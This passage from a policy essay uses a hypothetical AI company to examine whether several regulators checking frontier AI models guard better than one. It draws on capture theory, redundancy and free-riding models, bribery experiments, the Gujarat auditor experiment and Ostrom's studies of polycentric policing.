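Laffont objects that this comparison can make centralized regulation look better than it is, because it leaves out how a government would respond to the corruption. The comparison also changes when the permit is a safety check. Someone who qualifies for a passport should get one, so a low bribe is better than a high one. A company with a dangerous model should not get approval, so a high bribe is better because it stands in the company's way. Competition among safety regulators would lower the bribe needed for a lax approval, while stacked demands for bribes would raise it. But officials can also make those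 demands of companies with safe models.

### A worked example

Suppose Larch gains 100 from a lax decision on a dangerous model, and winning over one regulator costs 60, whatever the means. The table shows what Larch gains under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Whom Larch must win over | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | That body | 60 | 40 |
| Two bodies, any one can stop the release | Both | 120 | −20 |
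| Two bodies, both must agree to stop it | Either one | 60 | 40 |
| Two bodies, Larch picks its overseer | The one it picks | 60 | 40 |
| Two bodies with the same staff and information, any one can stop the release | One, and the other follows | 60 | 40 |

Influence is a bad investment only in the second arrangement. In the third and fourth, Larch can gain more than the table shows if one of the bodies costs less than 60 to win over. Bodies that compete for Larch's registration, perhaps because it brings them fees, might lower that price themselves.

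In the last row, winning over one body completely wins over the other. A partial effect can also be enough to remove the protection of a second body. If the first body costs 60 to win over and the second then costs only 20, Larch spends 80 and still makes a net gain of 20. The second body deters Larch only if it costs more than 40 to win over after the first has given in.

The result also depends on how much a lax decision is worth to the company. If it were worth 1,000 to Larch, winning over 16 separate bodies would cost 960, so it would take 17 to deter the company. A government is unlikely to keep up with a fast-growing industry by adding regulators.

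Another weakness of the any-one-can-stop rule is that it makes obstruction cheap. A competitor that would gain 100 from keeping Larch 4 off the market has to win over only one body, at a cost of 60. Under the all-must-agree rule it would need both, at a cost of 120. Stigler was mainly concerned with this kind of influence. He noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed a single new company to start flying the main routes since its creation in 1938.

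These calculations take the price of influence as given and ignore the possibility that each regulator may work less hard because another is also checking. Testing whether real companies and officials behave as the models predict requires experiments and studies of industries with several regulators.

### Influence without a purchase

A more basic objection is that companies gain much of their influence without buying it from each regulator separately. When a regulator relies on Larch's own test results, Larch can influence it without a deal, and a second regulator that accepts the same results adds nothing to Larch's costs.

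The same goes for a shared outlook. If officials at all three of Larch's regulators come from the same few companies, Larch might spend 60 once to encourage them all to see long tests as old-fashioned, rather than 60 for each body. A country that believes it has the second arrangement in the table may really have the last.

The argument that several regulators are harder to win over than one still has some force here. Companies would have to make a separate effort to persuade a cybersecurity agency that runs its own tests and recruits people who have never worked for an AI company. But the protection comes from the agency's separate evidence and staff, so a second agency without them would provide very little.

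### Making one regulator harder to win over

A government can also raise the price of influencing a single body. If winning over the safety institute cost 110 instead of 60, Larch would lose 10 by trying, and no second body would be needed. Laffont and Tirole treat legal penalties and ethics rules as ways to make influence more expensive, and their rewards for evidence have a similar effect. The government could also reduce Larch's gain from a lax decision. If liability for later harm cut that gain to 50, one body at the original price of 60 would be enough.

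Money for a second regulator might therefore be better spent on the first. This is clearest when the total budget is fixed. Suppose a better-staffed body costs more to win over, and splitting one budget between two bodies leaves each costing only 30. Even under the any-one-can-stop rule, Larch could win over both for 60, the same as the single body would have cost. Laffont similarly suggests that developing countries, where skilled regulators are scarce, begin with fairly centralized regulation in highly technical industries, train more people, and divide the work later where local knowledge is valuable. People who can test frontier AI models are scarce in rich countries too.

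Making a single regulator harder to win over has its own difficulties. Laffont and Tirole note that limits on officials' later employment have drawbacks when industry and government need the same experts, and they quote a specialist in administrative law who considered conflict-of-interest rules almost impossible to enforce except against flagrant violations. A company can also bypass the regulator by influencing the politicians who control it. A minister who can replace the head of the safety institute may be easier to win over than the institute itself, and if the same minister appoints the head of the cybersecurity agency, a second regulator adds little protection.

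## Theory: whether more checkers catch more

Even without capture, regulators miss dangers because they run the wrong test, misread a result or run out of time. The benefit of having several bodies check the same model depends on whether they make different mistakes, and on whether each still works as hard when it knows that others are checking too.

### The case for duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case that some duplication between agencies serves the same purpose as an aircraft's spare systems. Administrators tended to see duplication as waste. Landau begins with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau remarks that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system".

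Suppose three bodies examine Larch 4 for the same danger, any one of them can stop the release, and each misses the danger 30 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). It would be very hard to make a single body that reliable. The gains shrink quickly, though. The second body cuts the failure rate from 30 to 9 per cent, the third to 2.7 per cent, and a fourth would cut it to 0.8 per cent.

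Landau also favoured redundancy because it helps expose errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". A government with one report on Larch 4 has nothing to compare it with. If it has reports from two bodies and they disagree, it knows that somebody should look again, even if the second body has no power to stop anything.

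If all three bodies must agree to block a release, a single miss lets the model through. With the same failure rates, the probability of this is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657, compared with 0.027 when any one body can block the release.

### Failures with a shared cause

The 2.7 per cent figure no longer holds if all three bodies rely on test results from Larch. Suppose these results hide the danger in one dangerous model in ten from everybody who uses them. Each body still misses three dangers in ten overall, so it must miss about 22 per cent of the dangers that the results do not hide. All three bodies now fail together 11 per cent of the time, about four times as often as before. Adding more bodies barely helps, because even fifty would miss the one danger in ten that the results hide.

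Suppose instead that one of the three runs its own tests, which are no more accurate than Larch's but fail independently of them. All three then fail together about 4 per cent of the time. In this example, one independent set of tests lowers the failure rate more than any number of extra readers of Larch's report would.

(Under the all-must-agree rule, the shared cause slightly lowers the chance of a wrong release, from 66 to 58 per cent, because the bodies' failures now bunch together in the same cases. That is still a terrible rate.)

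The same problem has occurred in aviation. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the separate hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. The aviation community had thought it impossible to lose all three.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) divides related failures into those that cascade from one part to another and those that share an external cause. Regulators can suffer from both. If the safety institute clears Larch 4 first and the other two bodies look less closely as a result, the failure cascades. Having each body file its findings separately, which already helps against collusion, would prevent this. It would not help if the shared cause were Larch's misleading results, because all three bodies would still be relying on the same wrong number.

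### Why each body may check less

So far we have assumed that each body fails at a fixed rate, however many others there are. But checking is expensive, and a regulator may hope that somebody else will do it.

Suppose a thorough check of Larch 4 always finds the danger and takes 4 units of staff time. If the danger gets through, the public blames each body with a duty to check, and each loses the equivalent of 10 units. A single body would always check, since it would use 4 units to avoid losing 10.

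Each of two bodies would prefer the other to check. If they have agreed who will do it, there is no problem. If they haven't, each has to guess what the other will do, and in equilibrium each checks 60 per cent of the time. A body that doesn't check then has a 40 per cent chance of losing 10, an average loss of 4, which is the same as the cost of a check. In 16 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.4), neither checks. With three bodies, each checks about 37 per cent of the time, and nobody checks in about 25 per cent of cases. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

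The example understates the value of duplication because it assumes that one check is enough. If every check misses the danger three times in ten, a second check catches another 21 dangers in 100, which saves the second body 2.1 on average. The check costs 4, so a body that knows the other is checking will still do nothing. But the public might lose 100 from a dangerous release, in which case the second check saves the public 21 on average. The bodies check too little because they bear only a small part of the harm.

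Rewards can reverse the result. If finding the danger earned an agency praise worth 5, each agency would be better off checking, regardless of what the others did, so all of them would check. Rivalry between agencies can therefore be useful, and Freeman and Rossi count it among the possible advantages of shared authority.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. Earlier theories took the agencies' behaviour as given, but Ting's agencies choose how hard to work and have their own policy aims, which may conflict with the leader's. Duplication helps the leader when none of the agencies shares the leader's aims. It helps less when even one agency broadly does, and several agencies can then do worse than one, because the willing agency can leave the work to the others. On this view, a second AI regulator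 would be most useful to a government that had reason to doubt the first one's aims.

### Safeguards that backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was pressure to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He had three reasons:

- Shared faults: a second engine can keep an aircraft flying when the first one stops, but every extra engine is also one more that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. At a nuclear site, every extra guard is one more person who might be working for the attackers.
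- Shirking: guards who know that there are plenty of others may be less alert.
- Overconfidence, which Sagan calls overcompensation: people who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

All three could apply to frontier AI. Each body that tests Larch 4 needs access to it, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. If each body has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, five bodies have a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one leak. Overconfidence might lead Larch to cut back its own tests because three public bodies will be checking anyway. If those tests caught half of its dangerous models, dropping them would double both the number that reach the public bodies and the number that get past them.

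Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, managers hired guards whenever security seemed too low. Security rose at first, but the managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed the same, so more infiltrators got in and security fell again before it reached the target. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overconfidence alone did not reduce security, but it left the site more exposed to an infiltrator. Ghaffarzadegan chose simulation partly because real data on security are scarce. The results show that infiltration could defeat a hiring policy if it works as Sagan supposed, but not that it has done so anywhere. Yellman thinks Sagan overstated the pitfalls.

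### How gaps arise

When regulators leave a shared problem to one another, Buzbee (2003) calls the situation a "regulatory commons". On a common pasture, each herder keeps too many cattle because everybody shares the damage to the grass. Regulators similarly do too little because everybody shares the benefit of acting, while the regulator that acts carries the burden and may have to defend its right to be involved. The public also does not know which regulator to press, so none faces much pressure.

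In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Suppose that, before a disaster, a tester at the safety institute marked a worrying result as low priority, a manager shortened the follow-up, and an official at the cybersecurity agency assumed the institute had dealt with it. Each did something defensible, and it may be unfair to blame any one of them for the whole disaster. Thompson still argued for judging individuals on their own part in the outcome, rather than blaming only the person at the top or only the organisation as a whole.

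How blame is divided affects prevention as well as fairness. In the checking game, each of three bodies lost 10 if the danger got through. If they split a single loss of 10 equally, each would lose only 3.3, less than the 4 it would lose by checking, so none of them would check.

A gap in law, where no body has the power to act, differs from a gap in motivation, where at least one body could act but none finds it worthwhile. As an example of the first, Freeman and Rossi mention the criticism that American financial regulation, which five federal agencies shared, left certain non-bank financial companies unregulated. On the second, they note that agencies with shared responsibility may be more inclined to neglect their duties, because they can blame each other when a programme fails.

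A new regulator with broad powers can close a gap in law, but it may widen a gap in motivation because each existing body then has one more body to wait for. A *backstop* with a deadline is better at closing the gap in motivation, provided the law specifies which body must act and when. For example, Larch's consumer authority would know on day 61 that it was responsible for the decision. After a failure, the first thing to establish is whether any body had the legal power to act, though case reports often leave this unclear.

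### Coordination tools and their costs

Legislatures could merge all the bodies, but Freeman and Rossi doubt they will often manage it, and a merger may only move the conflict inside one organisation. Biber (2012), replying to them, expects the question of how far to combine or split decisions to stay open permanently. Freeman and Rossi mostly recommend keeping the agencies separate and making them work together, and they describe three main kinds of tool for doing so.

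The first is a duty to consult, which can be weak or strong. Under American pesticide law, the EPA must ask two other departments for their views on its rules, and must publish their comments with its own reply if they answer within 30 days. The duty is stronger for the commission that licenses hydroelectric dams, which must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it believes they conflict with its legal duties, and must publish its reasons if it rejects them. At the strong end, the Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste without the EPA's agreement.

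Consultation brings in knowledge that the lead agency lacks or would prefer to ignore, and keeps it clear who decides. But agencies can treat a weak duty to consult as a formality, and comments often arrive after the lead agency has in effect decided. Freeman and Rossi would require written public replies to comments, start consultation earlier and give the consulted agencies money for the work.

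Agencies can also sign a written agreement about who does what. Such agreements are quick to make and easy to change, but they are generally unenforceable in court, often unpublished and easy to neglect. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays to power lines across federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, yet applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies had to negotiate a new agreement that included a joint review and clear timelines.

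Joint rules bind agencies more firmly. In 2009 American carmakers faced separate standards from the EPA, the federal road safety agency and California. The two federal agencies then pooled data, examined each other's models of what the technology would cost, and wrote a joint rule. Each kept its own model, which preserved some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful. Joint rules are open to public comment and to challenge in court, but only 139 of the 3,572 federal rules in 2010 were joint. They are also slow to change, which is a serious drawback when AI companies release new models every few months.

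Freeman and Rossi also expect coordination to make capture harder, because a company cannot easily isolate an agency that has publicly aligned itself with another. They concede that where each agency has a veto, capturing one could disable the whole joint effort. Joint rules carry this risk. If the safety institute and the cybersecurity agency must both sign a new safety standard, Larch can block it by winning over either of them. Separate vetoes, which are good for safety when they apply to releases, can therefore make safety rules harder to adopt.

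Coordination also takes staff time, and staff who work closely together may become reluctant to challenge each other. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate may make accountability to the president less clear. Yet most policymaking between agencies happens without any formal requirement, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, which also reports that the average American law gives powers to almost three agencies.

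### The two missing numbers

Whether a third or fourth checker is worth having depends on how strongly the checkers' failures are correlated and how much less effort each one makes when others join. Theory can show what follows from given values of these two factors, but not what the values are.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows how much the benefit of adding guards depends on how far each addition lowers every guard's effectiveness. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of each one. Bunn instead assumes that each guard keeps 85 or 95 per cent of their previous effectiveness whenever another joins. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if their failures are otherwise independent.

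| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under the first assumption, three guards are already too many, and six are useless. Under the last, extra guards never do harm within this range. Bunn finds the first assumption implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think effectiveness collapses after a handful. In all three columns, though, guards shirk to some degree.

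Adding checkers could also make each one more effective. Bunn reports that guards at some American nuclear plants expected to run away from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and suggests that a larger force would be more likely to stand and fight. Similarly, a small regulator that fears a lawsuit from Larch might be more willing to act alongside a second regulator. But guards hired in a hurry may be less carefully vetted and trained, and several AI regulators recruiting at once from the same few experts could have the same problem.

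Bunn's solution is to collect data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already stage with harmless weapons. The guards know when a test is happening, so these exercises probably understate shirking. A government could test AI regulators similarly by giving them models with planted dangers, without telling them which models were part of the test. If two bodies each missed 30 dangers in 100 and their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same 9 or so. If they both missed the same 25, the second body would add very little. Repeating the exercise with each body working alone would show how much less carefully they check when they know somebody else is checking too.

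## Experiments on shared decisions and on auditors

Economists can test in a laboratory whether two officials are harder to corrupt than one. Many organisations require at least two people to approve an important decision, a rule called the four-eyes principle, and anti-corruption bodies often recommend it. Laboratory experiments on the rule have produced conflicting results. A large field experiment in India tested how auditors behave when the factories they inspect no longer choose and pay them, and its result was clearer.

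### One official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 participants at the University of Munich. Some played companies and others played officials. Each round had three steps:

1. The company had 12 units of money, each worth 5 euro cents, and could offer any part of it as a bribe. The experimenter tripled the offer, on the reasoning that money means more to a poor official than to a rich company.
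2. The official could accept the tripled bribe. An official who rejected it kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public.
3. An official who accepted could then do the company a favour or simply keep the money. The favour gave the company 16 units, but cost the official 4 and the public 24. If the official kept the money and did nothing, the public lost only 4.

In most sessions, "the public" was four other participants chosen at random. In the rest, a donation to Doctors without Borders stood in for the public. The instructions did not mention bribery. A purely selfish official would always take the money and do nothing in return, so a company that expected this would offer nothing. Corrupt deals therefore depended on trust, which the players could build because the same people played together for ten rounds.

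In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The corrupt deal failed if they never agreed, so either official could stop it alone, as under the any-one-can-stop rule.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25 per cent of possible cases. Pairs did so in 47 per cent when each official received the full bribe, and in 42 per cent when they had to split it. If each member of a pair had decided independently and been as corruptible as a single official, the rate would have been about 6 per cent.

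The officials' choices and messages help explain this. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed about the favour in 32 per cent of cases. In 73 per cent of those disagreements, the official who opposed the favour gave way, even though holding out would have stopped it. More than half of the statements in the messages were about getting more money from the company over time, and only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. Schikora concludes that the official with the better plan for making money tended to persuade the other.

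Pairs also bargained better than single officials. They were more likely to do the favour after a large bribe and, if anything, less likely after a small one, which gave companies a reason to pay more. The average bribe rose from about 3.2 units with one official to 4.2 with two who split it.

The pairs accepted bribes about as often as single officials did but were more likely to do the favour afterwards, so the result doesn't show that they were greedier. In many of the single officials' "failed" deals, the official cheated the company. The 192 participants also formed only 64 separate groups, so the sample was smaller than it looks.

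A second experiment had a similar result. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups of three in China and Germany. Group members could talk but had to agree on one decision. Groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when they offered bribes and when they received them. The accompanying dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai.

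### Whether the two can talk

Other experiments found that the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, reduced corruption. In Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment, two participants instead of one played the company, and both had to agree, without communicating, before a bribe was paid. This made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The result is more relevant to controls inside Larch, such as a rule that two managers must approve each payment, than to the number of regulators.

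Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the principle significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome of a bribe less certain. When they added go-betweens who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept, the whole benefit disappeared. A lobbyist who had recently left the safety institute might play a similar role for Larch by telling it which arguments or job offers would sway former colleagues.

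Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, looked for an explanation of the conflict. Group members could talk to each other in the Munich experiment and the one in China and Germany, but the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's experiment could not. Horten therefore ran a game with two officials in which only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding. A company started each round with 6 euros and each official with 2. If the company offered a bribe and both officials accepted, the company ended with 12 euros and each official with 4. Otherwise everyone kept their starting amount.

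Without the chat, each official accepted 50 per cent of bribes and both accepted in 25 per cent of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, each accepted only slightly more often, at 52 per cent, but the two made the same choice 79 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. As a result, both accepted in 41 per cent of cases.

This is weak evidence, because Horten's study was a student seminar paper with 177 participants, who played for imaginary euros and received snacks and drinks for taking part. The harm to society consisted of the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper for each successful bribe. But the result illustrates how talking can weaken a second veto without making either official more corruptible. Their decisions become correlated, just as regulators' mistakes do when they all rely on Larch's test results.

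Communication may not explain the whole conflict between the results. Even with the chat, Horten's pairs let through 41 per cent of bribes. Horten did not run a version with a single official, but one who accepted bribes as often as the individual members of these pairs would have let through 52 per cent. In Munich, pairs did worse than single officials. This may be because the Munich officials dealt with the same company for ten rounds and could work out a profitable long-term strategy, while Horten formed new groups every round.

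The results fit the theoretical argument for having regulators file their findings separately before discussing them with each other. They also suggest caution about joint panels that deal with the same few companies year after year.

### Who hires the auditor

The Indian experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state with some of the country's most polluted rivers. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit each year to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons to measure pollution.

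The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while factories paid about 24,000 ($480) on average, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

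Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
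- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

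Each plant still had one auditor, as before. What changed was who chose and paid that auditor, and whether anybody checked the auditor's work.

To measure false reporting, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59 per cent of the repeated readings were over it. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention. The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year, with "just below the limit" meaning between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

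| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when they worked under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

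Plants under the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

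The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Almost all the reduction in pollution from honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, which were the ones the board was likely to punish. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity or water in over 70 per cent of cases. Plants less than 50 per cent over the limit faced such penalties in under 10 per cent of cases.

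Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might be weaker over a longer period, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### Knowing that somebody will check again

The theory of free-riding suggests that people check less carefully when they know somebody else will check too. In Gujarat, however, auditors became more accurate when they knew there was a one-in-five chance of a repeat reading, probably because the repeat reading was a check on them. Two agencies that both test Larch 4 would have a similar reason to be careful if a third body compared their results and the less accurate agency lost money or reputation.

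The experiment offers a little direct evidence for this, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative. Towards the end, the colleges began repeating readings at plants under the old system. Auditors who had recently had such a plant rechecked became more accurate at other plants under that system, presumably because they realised that their work there might be checked too. A recent check made no difference at plants under the new system, where auditors already expected checks.

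Having a monitor may not be enough if nobody checks the monitor. *Can Honesty Oaths, Peer Interaction, or Monitoring Mitigate Lying?* used variants of a well-known experiment in which people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Pairs lied at least as much as individuals, even when one member had the job of monitoring the other. This result is about honesty, and neither experiment measures effort, so the shirking figures in the previous section are still assumptions.

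### From students and factories to AI regulators

The bribery experiments are a poor guide to whether a country should have a second AI regulator. The Munich participants earned about 14 euros on average and risked neither prison nor their careers. The paired participants also shared a single decision and usually had the same interests, so they resembled two officials in one office more than two agencies with different ministers, budgets and legal duties. An AI company is also more likely to influence officials through information, jobs or a shared outlook than through cash.

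A narrower finding, that people with a veto do not always use it, probably does carry over. The Munich officials could stop a harmful deal at little cost but often let a partner talk them out of it. Officials at the safety institute might similarly drop an objection to Larch 4 after a meeting where everyone else wanted to approve it.

The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence because it involved real companies, professional auditors and a regulator with real powers. Its main weakness is that plants under the new system got all the changes, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but the researchers had not randomised their timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose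 if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings auditors business if plants choose them. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same results.

AI safety is also much harder to measure than water pollution. Two engineers who sample the same outlet with the same method should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing whether Larch 4 can break into a hospital's computers may honestly disagree because one had more time or thought of a better approach. Paying testers for agreeing would encourage them to run the same standard tests instead of looking for unexpected dangers. Models with planted dangers would give the payer a known right answer, but only for the kinds of danger somebody had thought to plant.

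Random assignment may also be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while few organisations can test frontier AI models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would apply to a company as complicated as Larch. But longer assignments would also give Larch more time to win the auditor over. Whoever makes the assignments has to be independent of Larch, or the company could influence which auditor it gets.

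Despite these differences, the finding about who hires the auditor is likely to hold for AI. The same firms reported differently under the two systems, so the difference came from their incentives, not their skill or character. An *independent verifier* that Larch chooses and pays would have the same reason to be lenient. It could also be lenient more easily, because a vague safety test is easier to interpret favorably than a pollution reading. Requiring Larch to hire two verifiers would help little, since it could choose two lenient ones.

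## Field research on polycentric governance

Researchers can also compare places that already divide public work in different ways. The best-known research started with American cities, where political scientists asked whether a metropolitan area needs one government or can manage with dozens. This work provided the first real evidence for the idea of *polycentric oversight*, but most of that evidence concerns police patrols and natural resources, which are not much like a handful of very rich companies building AI.

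### From city government to a general theory

In the 1950s many American reformers thought that metropolitan areas had far too many governments. Counties, cities and special districts overlapped with one another and with state and federal agencies. Critics called this "organized chaos" and wanted one dominant government for each area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, called that ideal "Gargantua". They suspected that the apparent chaos was an orderly system, and saw no reason to assume that such a system was less efficient than a single government.

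Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, returned to the argument a decade later. He did not think that every polycentric system worked well, and he gave three conditions for an efficient one:

- Scale: the government responsible for a service covers roughly the area that the service affects.
- Cooperation: governments can set up joint work when it benefits them all.
- Conflict resolution: there is some other arrangement, such as a court, for settling disputes between them.

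Ostrom also admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the need for a general system of rules, which somebody has to enforce. He added that a polycentric system lasts only as long as no single group gains control of all the decision-making bodies. Having many centres therefore does not guarantee protection against capture by a dominant group.

Elinor Ostrom studied these ideas in the field, first with water suppliers and police forces and later with shared resources such as forests. She won a Nobel prize for research on how people govern such resources. Baldwin (2023) notes in *Empirical research on polycentric governance* that she made the link to the older theory explicit by subtitling her Nobel lecture "Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems".

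### Police forces in matched neighbourhoods

Around 1970, several national commissions wanted to merge or abolish small police forces. One recommended eliminating every force with fewer than ten full-time officers. Elinor Ostrom (1975), in *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, complained that the commissions listed small forces as if their size proved they performed badly.

Ostrom and her colleagues looked for neighbourhoods with similar housing, incomes, ages and racial make-up but police forces of different sizes. They then asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, whether the police had helped them and how they rated the police. Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks explain in *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (1977) that they preferred surveys to police records because forces record crime in different ways and may change their methods when judged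 on the figures.

The first study compared three small towns on the edge of Indianapolis with three city neighbourhoods next to them. All six areas were white and middle-class. The towns had 18 to 25 officers each, while the city force had more than 1,100. The city force did no better than any of the town forces on any measure. Residents of the city neighbourhoods were more often victims of crime, received help less often and waited longer for the police to arrive.

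The small forces were not clearly more efficient, though. They cost $12.76 per resident, while Whitaker and colleagues estimated that the city spent $10.72 per resident in the three neighbourhoods. The towns may have received more policing simply because they paid for more.

Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville also favoured small forces. Residents of matched areas reported almost identical rates of being stopped, which helped to rule out the possibility that small forces were popular because they were lenient with local people. In Chicago, the researchers compared two poor Black villages with three similar city neighbourhoods. The city spent about 14 times as much per resident, yet its residents reported no better experiences and rated the police slightly lower.

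The 1972 St Louis study was larger, with 44 neighbourhoods, and its results were more mixed. The table shows the share of neighbourhoods that did better than average on four of the measures, grouped by the number of officers in the force.

| Measure | 10 or fewer | 11 to 76 | 436 or 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| Fewer residents knew somebody the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |
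| More residents rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| More residents rated police–community relations outstanding | 67% | 50% | 9% |

Medium-sized forces did best on several measures, including how often the police helped residents, and large forces did best on mistreatment. The last column covers 11 neighbourhoods but only two forces, St Louis City and St Louis County, so it may reflect faults in those two rather than in large forces generally. Matching also cannot remove every difference between neighbourhoods. For example, people who choose to live in a small independent town may be more inclined to like its police.

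Whitaker and colleagues suggested that small forces did well because they put more of their officers on patrol, lost less information between layers of management and were easier for residents to influence. They planned further research to test these hypotheses.

The matched studies mainly examined the size of a force. An earlier reanalysis of a national survey also examined the number of forces in an area, which is closer to the question of one regulator or many. Its results contradicted the claim that fewer forces meant better or cheaper policing when the researchers counted forces per 100,000 inhabitants, but gave the claim some support, particularly on cost, when they used the plain number of forces.

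### Eighty metropolitan areas

The next project mapped which agencies provided which police services in 80 metropolitan areas. It left out areas with 1.5 million or more people and those that crossed a state line. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) counted 1,454 agencies that provided patrol, traffic control or criminal investigation directly to the public. The median patrol force had ten sworn officers.

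Police agencies serving the same area rarely duplicated each other's work. Some small-town forces patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police usually patrolled the motorways and left other roads to local forces. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across boundaries, often without a formal agreement.

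The small forces could concentrate on patrol because they got other services from elsewhere. Only 8 per cent of the 1,454 agencies ran their own crime laboratory, and only 15 per cent ran their own training for recruits. Eighty-three laboratories served all 80 areas, and nearly half of these laboratories belonged to state agencies. Most forces ran their own radio communications, but Elinor Ostrom and Parks later found that areas were more efficient when many agencies provided direct services such as patrol and only a few provided supporting ones such as radio and laboratory work.

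This is the most useful result for AI oversight. Like laboratory work, testing Larch 4 for hacking ability takes expensive equipment and scarce experts, so three regulators might reasonably share one test centre. But sharing would give them the common source of error described earlier. While a crime laboratory's mistake usually affects one case, a flawed test of Larch 4 could affect millions of users.

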